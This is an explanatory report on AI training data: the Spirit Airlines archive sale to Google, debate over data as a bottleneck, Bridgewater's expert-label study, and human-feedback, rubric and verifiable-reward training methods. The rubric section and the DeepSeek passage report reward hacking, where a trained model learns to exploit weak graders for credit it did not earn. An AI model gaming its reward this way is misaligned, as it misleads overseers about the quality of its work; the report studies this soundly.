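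Smaller sales bring far lower prices. The chief executive of Turing, another data supplier, told The Information that his company had bought the code of five to ten failed startups for an average of tens of thousands of dollars each. SimpleClosure, which helps startups shut down, also sells the records they leave behind. Shao found no reliable market price for a failed company's data, because the public figures mix completed sales with offers and advertised rates.

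### How an archive becomes a simulated workplace

These archives would add very little as ordinary pretraining text. Spirit's messages contain an estimated 30 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the 15 trillion Meta used for Llama 3. Micro1 uses company data to build reinforcement learning environments, simulated workplaces where an AI agent can practise a job. Micro1 says real work involves "incomplete information, competing priorities and exceptions that require judgment", which invented exercises tend to lack.

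For example, a developer could build one from an airline's archive. Suppose the archive contains a complaint from a passenger who missed a connecting flight. The developer would replace the names of the passenger and the staff, then gather everything connected with the case. That could include the complaint ticket, the emails, the staff's chat messages, the flight record and the refund policy in force that day.

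The developer then picks the moment when an employee had to make a decision and recreates the employee's computer as it was then. The agent gets a working copy of the inbox, the ticket system and the policy folder, with no later records. Another language model can play the passenger or a supervisor, using the original messages as a guide. The agent reads the complaint, looks up the flight and the policy, asks questions if it needs to, and decides whether to pay a refund.

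When the agent finishes, a program checks whether the refund followed the policy and whether the agent recorded it correctly. The results become the reward, and the agent can try the same case hundreds of times. The developer can also turn one old complaint into many exercises by changing the length of the delay or the type of ticket.

An archive like this can supply content (the refund policy), demonstrations (the employee's handling of the complaint) and judgements (a supervisor's decision to approve or reverse the refund). The supervisor was not rating an AI model, but the decision still records what the company wanted. Company records could therefore reduce the need to pay people for new demonstrations and ratings, which more web pages would not do.

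The old decisions may have been wrong, though, and someone has to choose which ones the agent should learn from. The archive also records only what happened after the employee's choice. If the employee gave a refund and the agent offers a hotel room instead, the archive doesn't show how the passenger would have responded, so another model has to predict the reply. The simulation is therefore likely to become less realistic the further the agent departs from what the staff did.

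### The auction of Spirit Airlines' records

The best-documented sale of company records is by Spirit, an American low-cost airline that shut down on 2 May 2026 during its second bankruptcy in two years. Members and staff of the flight attendants' union found a plan in the bankruptcy filings to auction the airline's internal data, according to CWA District 2-13's *AFA-CWA Raises Alarm Over Personal Data Auction*. Google won the auction on 14 August with a $10 million bid. Mercor, which supplies AI training data, bid $7.5 million and became the backup buyer.

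Besides the emails and Teams messages, the archive included calendars, spreadsheets and about 30 million lines of code. Outlook Business' *Google To Buy Bankrupt Spirit Airlines' Business Data For $10 Mn*, which draws on Bloomberg Law, also lists price data for 7.2 billion flights by competitors and about 7.5 billion passenger transactions since 2008. The sale excluded 97.5 million passenger profiles and about 50 million loyalty programme records.

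The $10 million price works out to less than two cents for each of the archive's roughly 600 million messages, even if the rest of the archive is valued at nothing. JetBlue paid nearly six times as much, $58.5 million, for Spirit's take-off and landing slots at LaGuardia airport. The low price for the data doesn't show how much it could improve a model, because the auction had few bidders and they had few similar sales to guide them.

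The Association of Flight Attendants-CWA objected within days. The sale agreement excluded consumers' personal data, but most of the people in the archive were employees. *‘Adding insult to injury’* (Hong, 2026) quotes the union's filing, in which the union called the deal's privacy design "consumer-facing" and its contents "disproportionately employee-facing". The union wanted Spirit to remove anything traceable to a worker, but said it did not want to stop the sale or prevent Spirit from making money from its data.

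Google replied that a third party would de-identify the data, removing or replacing whatever identified a person, before Google received it. It also said it had "no interest" in personal information about employees. The court had planned to consider the sale on 19 August but postponed its decision several times.

During the delay, Micro1 offered $12.5 million, 25% more than Google's offer. Shao reports that it also promised to exclude sensitive employment material, destroy the raw employment records after processing, and let an independent reviewer examine 1% of the cleaned data. But Micro1 intended to pass the data to several AI companies that it did not name in its filing. The court-appointed privacy ombudsman, Lucy Thomson, said she would need more time to investigate Micro1 if the court considered it as the buyer.

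### Why removing names may not be enough

The union also worried that the cleaned data would keep its "referential integrity", meaning that records about the same person or case stay linked after the names are removed. If a program replaces Maria Lopez with "Employee 4821" in her emails, it has to use the same label in her calendar, her chat messages and the tickets she handled to keep the links. Without them, a developer could not follow a complaint from the first email to the refund, and the archive would be far less useful for building a simulated workplace.

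The same links let small facts about a person accumulate. Suppose five facts about Employee 4821, such as her job, her home airport, the year she joined, the month she took leave and a language she speaks, are each true of one person in ten. Out of 91,000 accounts, the first fact leaves 9,100 possibilities, the second 910, the third 91, the fourth about nine and the fifth about one. Real facts overlap, so identifying her might take a few more than five, but an archive covering years of someone's working life contains hundreds. A former colleague might recognise her from a single unusual incident.

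Giving each person a new label in every message would prevent this, but would make a case hard to follow from one message to the next. A compromise is to keep each person's label the same within one complaint or project and change it for the next. A developer could still reconstruct the complaint, but not one person's work across many cases. An agent trained on the data therefore could not learn from long relationships between colleagues, or from how a manager's decisions changed over the years.

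De-identification also doesn't protect information that is sensitive no matter whom it concerns. Airline staff report their own mistakes and safety problems because the airline promises to keep the reports confidential. IBTimes UK's *Over 120 US Lawmakers Urge Google to Strip Spirit Staff's Medical* quotes Jason Ambrosi, who leads the Air Line Pilots Association, on the effect of selling them: "Break that trust and people stop reporting." Removing the pilot's name from a report would not fully answer that concern. A model may also memorise and repeat personal details that de-identification missed.

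### The revised deal

On 5 October the ombudsman recommended approval, provided that Spirit removed or de-identified its customers' personal information. Three days later, 121 members of Congress, led by Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Steven Horsford, wrote to the heads of Google and Spirit. They asked the companies to leave out employee data wherever possible and to arrange an independent review before transferring any data. They also cited the view of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that data without names can sometimes still identify people.

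The union withdrew its objection on 9 November, after Google accepted stricter terms. Smalley (2026) reports in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google* that the new agreement excludes medical data, drug and alcohol test results, safety and disciplinary records, and identification documents. Infobae cites Skift as reporting that payroll, biometric data and union grievances are also excluded. Tonic AI will de-identify the remaining data under the international standard ISO 27559, and an independent assessor chosen in consultation with the union will review the result. Google must process the data in a secure environment and may not try to identify anyone in it.

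The agreement also lets Google withdraw if the cleaning removes more than 8% of the data, according to a WIRED report relayed by Infobae. Spirit's creditors could lose $10 million if Tonic AI removes too much, so they have a reason to prefer light cleaning. The independent assessor matters because neither the buyer nor the seller gains financially from more thorough cleaning.

Judge Sean Lane approved the sale on 17 November, finding that the procedures for preparing the data complied with the applicable data protection laws. Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs the privacy company Cloaked, told Smalley that the sale still puts employees at risk, because every copy, licence or breach gives someone another chance to connect the records. Google's promise would not bind anyone who stole the data.

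According to Báo Mới's *Google đạt thỏa thuận mua dữ liệu nội bộ để huấn luyện*, US bankruptcy law mainly protects customers' data and has no equivalent mechanism for employees' information. The employees had written their emails for work, some of them decades ago, and nobody had asked them whether a technology company could use the emails to train AI. The union's president, Sara Nelson, told WIRED that it would seek data protection clauses in its contracts with other airlines.

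Ari Ezra Waldman, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, called the revised deal a fairly good result for the employees, but suggested that banning such sales would be simpler. Spirit's workers won their protections because they had a union that read the court filings and could pay lawyers to object. Employees of a failed startup usually have neither a union nor a public hearing, and may never learn that someone has sold their messages.

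## Is private data what limits frontier models?

AI developers pay for company records and experts' time because both improve their models. They pay for chips and researchers for the same reason, so data can improve models without being the bottleneck. The bottleneck is the input that would improve models most if developers spent a little more on it at current prices.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that spending another $10 million on computing would raise a model's test score by 0.2 points, and spending it on data would raise the score by 0.5. Data is then the bottleneck, and a sensible developer would move money from computing to data. Developers buy the most useful data first, so each further purchase helps less, until another $10 million would raise the score equally whether spent on data or computing. The bottleneck therefore tends to disappear unless something stops developers from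 buying more useful data. For example, owners might refuse to sell, or developers might not know which data is worth having.

### Who calls data the bottleneck

Bobby Samuels, the chief executive of Protege, makes the claim most plainly in *The world needs an AI lab — for Data*, published in the newsletter of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He writes that what holds AI back is "Not compute, not architecture, but data." Protege cleans up data from organisations such as medical labs, production studios and soccer leagues, then sells access to it, according to Mascarenhas in *The One-Year-Old Startup Notching Data Deals For Model Makers*.

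Samuels argues from the history of ImageNet, a collection of 3.2 million labelled pictures that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her team spent three years assembling. They released it in 2009, but researchers did not use it to train AlexNet, the model that set off the deep learning boom, until 2012. AlexNet could not have existed without ImageNet, but something else it needed was still missing when the dataset was released.

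Samuels also writes that the core problem is a lack of expertise in preparing data rather than a lack of data. If he is right, buying more archives like Spirit Airlines' would achieve little until someone learned to turn them into good training material.

Brendan Foody, who runs Mercor, makes a similar claim about people. PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026) quotes him saying that "AI is only as useful as the human expertise behind it". Mercor sells that expertise by hiring doctors, lawyers and other professionals to train and test models. Its November funding round valued it at $20 billion. CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026) lists Nvidia, which sells the chips developers use to train models, among the investors.

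Samuels and Foody would both gain if developers spent more on data. They may still be right, and outsiders can test their claim. If it is true, progress should slow as developers use up public text, exclusive data should give its owner a lasting lead, and spending should move toward data.

### Progress has not slowed

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. In the table that Epoch AI published in May 2026, GPT-4 scores 126 and GPT-5, which came out almost two and a half years later, scores 150, a rise of about 10 points a year. GPT-5.5 Pro reached 159 in April 2026, and Epoch's September page on GPT-6 Astra gives that model 167, so the best score has risen by about 16 points a year since GPT-5. These figures show no sign of a slowdown, but they are too uncertain to prove that progress sped up (Epoch's interval for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 156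 to 167).

This is strong evidence that a shortage of text had not already slowed the field by autumn 2026. It is weaker evidence against Samuels. Epoch forecasts that public text could last until 2032, so the slowdown may not be due yet. Developers have also been buying private data throughout this period, which may partly explain the steady rise.

Benchmarks are an imperfect measure too. Lambert (2026) points out in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that the skills that benchmarks focus on shift every 12 to 18 months, and that Google's Gemini 3 had excellent scores but little relevance to the agents people were using. A shortage of private data could hold models back in kinds of work that the index hardly covers.

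### Leads last for months

If exclusive data gave a lasting advantage, developers without it would fall further behind over time. People often compare closed models with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026. That lag is slightly longer than the three months it measured previously. For example, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5.

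The lag also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists gaps of six to seven months in cyber capabilities and about seven months in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones and finds that the public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may arise because some of the outside companies that host open models for testers run them badly.

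According to Lambert, the leading US labs pay "astronomical sums" for new datasets and simulated workplaces, and fast followers, often in China, stay close by buying them later "at a steep discount". Vendors can sell the same data repeatedly because it is non-rival, meaning that one developer's use doesn't reduce what is available to others (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, *The Economics of AI Training Data*, 2025). If a vendor could sell the same environment to five developers for $1 million each, a developer who wanted to be the only buyer would have to offer more than $5 million. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that some buyers pay for exclusive rights.

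Other reporting fits Lambert's account. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. The estimate doesn't show how much of that pays for material the vendors had already sold to American labs. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year, partly to win Chinese model developers as customers.

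Even if a developer keeps its data private, it has to let customers use the model, so followers can also collect the model's answers and train on them. This lets them copy what the model learned without buying the data behind it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that about 4 billion tokens of answers are enough to transfer much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ability to another model, and that the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude.

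Private data may not be the main cause of the remaining lag. The same Epoch essay calls computing power the biggest factor in determining which companies can compete at the frontier. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The essay expresses doubt that copying and clever methods can make up for such a gap, though it describes its evidence as limited. Companies with more computing power also tend to have more money for data, so we can't tell from the lag alone which matters more.

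Lambert expects private data to matter more in future. Programmers have published vast amounts of code, but data for accounting, law and healthcare is much harder to get, and he thinks open models will struggle to keep up in those fields.

### Spending has moved toward data, from almost nothing

The market research firm Gartner (2026) forecasts that the world will spend $6.48 billion on "AI data" in 2027 and $1,890 billion, about 290 times as much, on AI infrastructure. According to Tom's Hardware, the four biggest cloud and internet companies planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026 alone. That is more than 110 times Gartner's 2027 forecast for data.

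However, Gartner expects spending on data to almost quadruple in 2026 and double again in 2027, while spending on infrastructure grows by 47% and then 32%. Developers would behave this way if they had found that data was worth more than they were paying for it. In dollars, though, Gartner expects infrastructure spending to grow far more between 2026 and 2027, by $459 billion compared with $3.4 billion for data.

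Neither comparison settles the question, because whether data is the bottleneck depends on what the next dollar would achieve, and total spending doesn't show that. Much of the infrastructure serves users rather than training new models. Spending on data could also stay low because data is scarce, if most owners refuse to sell at any price.

Gartner's category also seems too small to cover the whole data business. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, with about 91% coming from companies that build foundation models. By June, Mercor was earning at a rate of $2 billion a year. If it kept up that rate, its 2026 revenue would be about $1.6 billion, half of Gartner's figure for the whole world. Scale AI, Surge AI and Handshake AI sell similar services.

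The most likely explanation is that Gartner counts most of this revenue in another category. Mercor passes about two thirds of its revenue to the professionals it hires, so its customers mainly pay for people's work, which could fall under the $586 billion that Gartner forecasts for AI services in 2026. Other estimates define the market differently. Quartz (2026) cites Fortune Business Insights, which valued the market for training datasets at $3.59 billion in 2025, more than four times Gartner's figure for that year. Data brokers also quote $45 billion, but that figure has no traceable source. It is about seven times Gartner's forecast for 2027 and is very unlikely to be right unless it includes data sold for purposes other than training AI.

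Prices are better evidence of which data developers want. Huxiu reports that sellers quote Chinese developers 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for one record of a user's behaviour, and about 10,000 yuan ($1,500) for a recording of a complete task. These are only asking prices, but they are thousands of times what Google bid per message for Spirit's archive. This suggests that developers value a record of how someone did a job far more than ordinary office text.

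Huxiu also reports that developers have started to measure how much the data they buy improves their models. They run ablations, which means training a model with and without a dataset and comparing the results, and they blacklist suppliers whose data is poor. Ablations come close to measuring directly whether data is a bottleneck. If developers published the results alongside those of the same test for extra computing power, outsiders would not have to rely on market totals.

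### What Bridgewater's experts added

The best evidence that private data can beat a better model comes from Bridgewater, the world's largest hedge fund. Its researchers published *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* in June 2026 with Thinking Machines Lab, whose training service they used.

They tested models on six routine jobs. Three were about relevance: whether a news article matters to a senior investor, whether a central bank document signals where interest rates are going, and whether a research document helps to answer an investor's question. The other three were to separate original analysis from boilerplate in documents and emails. Bridgewater's investors find these jobs trivial but have trouble explaining how they do them. For example, they would ignore an article about President Trump's claim to Greenland but read one about his threat of new tariffs on China.

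Versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini averaged about 50% accuracy when the prompt only stated the task. Detailed instructions from Bridgewater's experts raised this to the mid-70s, and automatic methods for improving prompts did not raise it further. The best result was 78.2%, which Hedge Fund Alpha's *Bridgewater Teams Up With Ex-OpenAI CEO To Build AI* attributes to GPT-5.5. Investors wanted at least 80% before they would trust a system in their daily work.

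The researchers then trained Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba that scored 44.8% before training. They first bought labels from non-experts, but many of the labels were wrong. Having investors check them all would have cost too much, so the researchers trained a model on the flawed labels and ran it on the same documents. They sent the investors only the cases where the model's output differed from the label, because those cases were either hard or mislabeled.

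The finished model scored 84.7% on documents held back from training. It made about 30% fewer mistakes than the best frontier model and cost one fourteenth as much to run. Bridgewater's own version of the study, *Learning to replicate expert judgment in financial tasks*, credits "proprietary investor-taste labels, not merely public financial text". Some of the documents were ordinary news articles that any developer could license, but nobody else had the investors' verdicts on them.

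The labels alone were not enough to beat GPT-5.5. The model trained on them with a standard reinforcement learning method scored 73.5%, below GPT-5.5. The rest of the gain came from changes to the training method, and removing any one of three main changes lowered the score to between 72% and 75%. Bridgewater also compared a model trained on its labels with models that had only read its instructions. The study doesn't include a frontier model trained on the same labels, which might have done better still.

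The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* adds that the comparison was not independent, since both companies have something to sell. The tests also measured agreement with Bridgewater's investors. Another fund might mark the same articles differently, and Bridgewater's model could then lose its advantage.

A follow-up weakens the case for private data in particular. Bridgewater (2026) used BIRD, a public dataset of questions that a model has to turn into database queries. One part of the dataset was checked, and 52.8% of its items had errors. After training on a corrected version, the open model Kimi K2.6 scored 88.55% on a corrected test, above GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5. Bridgewater concluded that label errors had been the limiting factor. The questions were already public, and the improvement came from careful checking, which any developer could pay for.

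### Who keeps the know-how

Bridgewater kept its experts' judgements and trained its own model on them. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, thinks most companies are giving such knowledge away. *Big Tech's top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much* (Nolan, 2026) reports his warning that companies are "paying twice" for AI, once for the tokens and again in the knowledge they hand over. He argues that models learn from the prompts people write and "especially the corrections people make when the model is wrong". An AI company could then use what it learned to compete with its own customers.

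Corrections are valuable for the same reason as Bridgewater's labels. When an accountant changes a model's draft, the change records a judgement she may never have written down. But as of July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft promised in their standard business contracts not to train on customers' content by default, and there was no public evidence that any had broken that promise. AI companies may still have other ways to obtain such judgements. For example, when their engineers set up an agent at a customer's office, they and the customer's staff may write test cases and grading rules together, and the individual contract determines who owns them.

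Nadella recommends that companies keep their data in private "learning environments" and use software that lets them switch between AI providers, both of which Microsoft sells. Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, makes much the same complaint about AI companies, and Palantir sells a platform that it says will protect customers from them. Their commercial interest doesn't make the advice bad, and the Bridgewater study is a fair example of what a company can gain by following it.

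Private data may therefore give a more lasting advantage to the organisation that produced it than to an AI company that buys it. A vendor can resell a simulated workplace to a rival lab, but Bridgewater has no reason to sell its investors' verdicts. Gartner (2026) expects spending on specialised models to triple in 2026, to $4.9 billion, but still expects spending on general models to be almost five times as high. Mercor has told investors that companies building general models will provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030.

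### Which tasks need private data

Private data matters least in mathematics and most kinds of programming, because public material is plentiful and a program can check the answers. Developers behind the frontier have caught up quickly in these areas. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judges that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's revenue of more than $65 billion a year.

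In law, accounting and medicine, public material covers the rules much better than the work of applying them. Developers can find the tax code online, but not the spreadsheets and emails in which an accountant applied it to a messy case. Private records probably matter a great deal in these fields, where Samuels's argument is most convincing. But thousands of firms hold similar records, so a developer who can't buy from one can try another, and any lead one developer gains is likely to shrink as vendors sell to more customers.

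Some tasks depend on private facts, such as how much stock a warehouse holds today or what medicines a patient takes. Training is a poor way to supply these facts because they change after training ends. The model instead needs permission to look them up when someone asks.

Private data is indispensable when the right answer is whatever a particular organisation wants, as it was for Bridgewater's news articles. A frontier developer can't remove that limit by buying more data. If one fund's investors mark an article as relevant and another's mark it as irrelevant, a general model trained on both sets of labels still needs to be told which fund it is answering for.

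## How much human judgement does training still need?

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for its 2022 work on teaching GPT-3 to follow instructions. The training data had about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations and 33,000 prompts with ranked answers (Ouyang et al., 2022). Each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs, so the contractors supplied between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. Developers have since replaced much of this work with written principles, automatic checks and grading rubrics. These methods still depend on people, but they need far less human time per answer, and the remaining work usually takes more skill.

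### Comparisons overtook demonstrations

A year later, Meta collected 27,540 demonstrations and 1,418,091 comparisons for its own chatbot, or about 51 comparisons for every demonstration (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *Llama 2*). The researchers had checked 180 examples and found that the fine-tuned model's answers were often as good as people's. Contractors could still judge which of two good answers was better, so their time was more useful for comparisons.

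But comparisons go out of date. As Llama 2 improved, its answers grew less like the ones used to train its reward model, which can quickly make a reward model less accurate. Meta therefore gathered new comparisons of the latest versions' answers every week. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of the same process, in which contractors also edited the better answer to improve it. A developer using this method can't buy one large set of comparisons and rely on it for every later model.

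### AI feedback under written principles

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic's researchers trained a chatbot to handle harmful requests without asking people which answers were harmful. They wrote roughly ten principles, which they called a constitution, and had a model apply them.

The researchers began with a model trained only to be helpful. When asked how to break into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app. They told the model to criticise this answer using one of the principles and then rewrite it. The new version advised against the idea. They repeated this step with other principles picked at random, then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the final rewrites.

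The fine-tuned model then wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a model chose the better one according to a principle. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and on people's comparisons of which answers were more helpful. Reinforcement learning then worked as it does with human feedback.

People still wrote the principles, compared answers for helpfulness and supplied many of the harmful prompts. They also judged the finished chatbot, and preferred it to versions trained on human labels for harm. But the judges had instructions to favour the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, while the contractors who provided the earlier labels had rewarded evasive ones. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from clearer instructions rather than better labels.

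Ten principles are short enough for anyone to read, unlike tens of thousands of labels, whose combined effect nobody can work out by reading them. But a badly worded principle can do more damage than a careless contractor, because the model may apply it to thousands of comparisons. Bai and colleagues admit that they chose their principles in a fairly ad hoc way and recommend that a wider group of people revise them.

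### Rewards from an answer key

In mathematics and programming, a program can often score an answer without judging its quality. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *DeepSeek-R1* to train R1-Zero from a pretrained model, without demonstrations or a reward model. The reward was an accuracy score plus a format score, weighted equally. For accuracy, a mathematics answer earned 1 if it matched the answer key and 0 if it didn't, while code had to pass a set of tests. The format score depended on whether the model had put its reasoning and its answer between the right markers.

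R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question, and the algorithm compared each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct and all of them follow the format. The accuracy rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, so the algorithm makes the correct answers more likely. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. Someone therefore has to keep finding questions that the model only sometimes gets right.

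The program scored about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps, with 512 answers per step. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common answer from 16 attempts.

People had already written the exam and competition questions and their answers. For programming problems whose tests were not public, DeepSeek had a model propose tests, then used known correct and incorrect solutions to choose which to keep. The team left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check. The researchers note that the pretraining text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, which probably helped the model produce plausible solutions. The experiment shows that a model can learn to reason better without human ratings, but not that it could have done so without human text.

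R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. The model also scored only 46.6% on IF-Eval, a test of following explicit instructions. To make its successor, R1, more readable, annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more natural style. A model then produced more examples in that style, and people checked the results. R1 scored 83.3% on IF-Eval.

For open-ended requests, DeepSeek trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers judged by another DeepSeek model. R1's last stage of training, which included this reward, raised its score on the chatbot benchmark ArenaHard from 75.6% to 92.3%. This is weak evidence that people would like the answers better, because a model also scores ArenaHard and DeepSeek had used the benchmark's own prompt format to judge its pairs. DeepSeek used this reward only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because training on it for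 longer could lead the model to exploit it. DeepSeek says a dependable reward for tasks such as writing remains hard to build.

### One rubric, thousands of memos

Most professional writing has no answer key, but an expert can often list what a good answer should contain. A rubric is a list of this kind with a weight for each item. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested rubrics as a source of reward in *Rubrics as Rewards*. In one version, a language model decided whether an answer met each item, and the reward was

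reward = total weight of the items met / total weight of all items

Suppose a supplier has delivered late and a client wants to know whether she can cancel the contract. The contract lets her cancel only if the supplier still hasn't delivered 30 days after a written warning, which she hasn't sent. A lawyer spends an hour writing the rubric below, and a model uses it to grade a legal memo.

| The memo should: | Weight | Met? |
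|---|---|---|
| Conclude that the client can't cancel yet | 4 | Yes |
| Identify the 30-day clause | 3 | Yes |
| Give the earliest date she could cancel if she sent a warning today | 3 | No |
| Explain that the 30 days start with a written warning | 2 | Yes |
| Address the supplier's best defence, that she accepted late deliveries before | 2 | No |
| Apply the law named in the contract | 2 | Yes |
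| Cite only real cases | 1 | Yes |
| Recommend sending the warning now | 1 | Yes |
| List any missing facts | 1 | Yes |
| Put the conclusion first | 1 | Yes |

The memo earns 15 of 20 points, or 0.75. A program can make 100 versions of the case by changing the names, dates and sums, and update the expected answers to match. If the model writes 16 memos for each version and goes through the set twice, the grader uses the lawyer's rubric to score 3,200 memos. Marking them by hand at 15 minutes each would take 800 hours and cost $80,000 at $100 an hour. The rubric costs $100, plus the computing power to run the grader.

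Someone also has to check the grader's work. If the lawyer re-marks 1% of the memos, she spends another eight hours, far longer than writing the rubric took, but her total is still only nine hours instead of 800.

The check matters because graders make mistakes that a model can learn to exploit. A memo might mention the 30 days without giving a date and still get credit for the third item, raising its score to 0.90. Reinforcement learning would then make such memos more common. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by having three frontier models re-mark the answers. When they trained a model with a weak grader, the share of newly credited medical items that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both graders gave credit for partly met items, claims that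 an answer only implied, and passages on the right topic that missed the point.

Even a perfect grader can't catch a fault that the rubric doesn't cover. Suppose the memo also tells the client to withhold payment for an earlier delivery, which would breach her contract. No rubric item mentions payment, so the memo loses no points. The lawyer could add an eleventh item, but only after someone had read the memo and noticed the problem.

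Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar gap with the stronger grader. Judges using the rubric preferred the model's answers from after training, while judges without it preferred those from before. The later answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. These judges were also models, so their preferences are not conclusive, but the result is a good reason for people to keep reading whole answers.

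Models can write rubrics too. Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by doctors. A model trained with the doctors' rubrics scored 34.8%, and one trained with rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers scored 35.9%. When the rubric-writing model had no reference answers, the score fell to 32.0%. A model can therefore do much of the drafting, but it seems to write better rubrics when it has a good answer to work from.

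*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) goes further by having several frontier models propose rubric items, which another step then merges. It also separates items that a program can check, such as the date in the memo, from those that need a model's judgement. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites work in which combining rubrics with verifiable rewards did better than using either alone.

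Rubrics work only for standards that experts can put into words, which Bridgewater's investors had trouble doing when they chose relevant articles.

### What developers disclose

Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2026 training summaries show that people still supply preferences and worked examples, but not in what proportion, so outsiders can't tell whether Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra needed more or fewer human judgements than Llama 2. TIME reported in June 2025 that AI companies closely guard what they ask experts to do, because rivals could copy it.

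DeepSeek has been more open. It revised its R1 paper in January 2026, but the model it describes was already a year old, and frontier developers may now use different methods.

### Why spending on people is rising

The companies that supply experts are growing quickly. Handshake, which began as a student recruitment site, built an AI business with about $1 billion in annual revenue in just over a year, according to Huxiu's *Handshake AI业务一年从零增长至10亿美元收入，转型成AI训练数据服务商* (2026). Micro1's annual revenue rate rose from $100 million to $500 million in eight months, Inc. Russia reported, citing TechCrunch.

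Mercor, Handshake and Micro1 together have revenue of about $3.5 billion a year, including Mercor's $2 billion. The reported net figures for Handshake and Micro1 suggest they pay experts about two thirds of their revenue, as Mercor does. Experts would then receive about $2.3 billion a year. All of these figures come from the companies or from unnamed sources.

Pay varies widely. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* lists top rates at Mercor of $250 an hour for a dermatologist, $150 for a poet and $45 for a video editor. Мінфін's *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (2026), citing Business Insider, reported in February that Mercor was paying more than $1.5 million a day and had over 30,000 contractors. That averages about $50 per contractor per day, so on a typical day most must have worked little or not at all, or earned far less than the top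 rates. By June, two thirds of Mercor's revenue came to about $3.7 million a day.

Higher pay doesn't guarantee that a person did the judging. Mercor told Mint that it had caught some contractors using AI to critique AI output, and it requires its contractors to install time-tracking software.

Spending can rise while human time per answer falls because developers now score far more answers and hire more expensive people. As an invented example, suppose a developer once paid people $20 an hour to spend one minute on each of a million answers, for a total of about $330,000. It now scores a billion answers with 100,000 rubrics, each of which takes an expert two hours to write at $100 an hour. The rubrics cost $20 million, 60 times as much, but human time per answer has fallen from 60 seconds to 0.72 seconds.

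Developers keep needing new rubrics because a task stops being useful once the model succeeds on every attempt. Garrett Lord, Handshake's chief executive, argues that each generation of models needs harder tasks, so demand continues to grow. He has an interest in saying so, but the arithmetic of R1-Zero's training supports the claim.

Public tests also don't yet cover many kinds of work. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* found that only 208 of 923 American occupations had a task with at least five prompts in the 29 public benchmarks it examined. Mercor sells such tests, and its count excludes tests that developers keep private.

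The suppliers are also automating their work. Handshake is developing an automatic grader called Gandalf, and Micro1 sells video descriptions that its software generates without human help. Mercor expects its gross margin to rise from 33% in the second quarter of 2026 to 56% in 2030, according to 茄子. If payments to experts remain its main cost, the share of revenue spent on them would fall from about 67% to 44%. Mercor would still pay experts more in total if its revenue grew by more than about half over that time.

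## How does a model learn from video and sensor data without labels?

Developers can train a model on a recording without rubrics or answer keys because the recording already contains what happened next. They hide part of it, have the model predict that part, and adjust the model's parameters to reduce the error. Researchers call this self-supervised prediction. Pretraining on text works this way, with the next token hidden. Developers can also hide later frames or patches of the picture in a video, or the next joint readings in a robot's log.

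A world model could learn this way that a glass pushed off a table will fall. To control a robot, the model also has to predict what will happen if the robot moves in a particular way, and something has to rank the possible outcomes. People still supply part of what is needed for both the prediction and the ranking.

### Predicting pixels

The simplest measure of error compares the predicted picture with the real one, pixel by pixel. If x is the real frame, x̂ is the prediction and N is the number of pixel values, then

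pixel loss = (1/N) × Σ (x̂ᵢ − xᵢ)²

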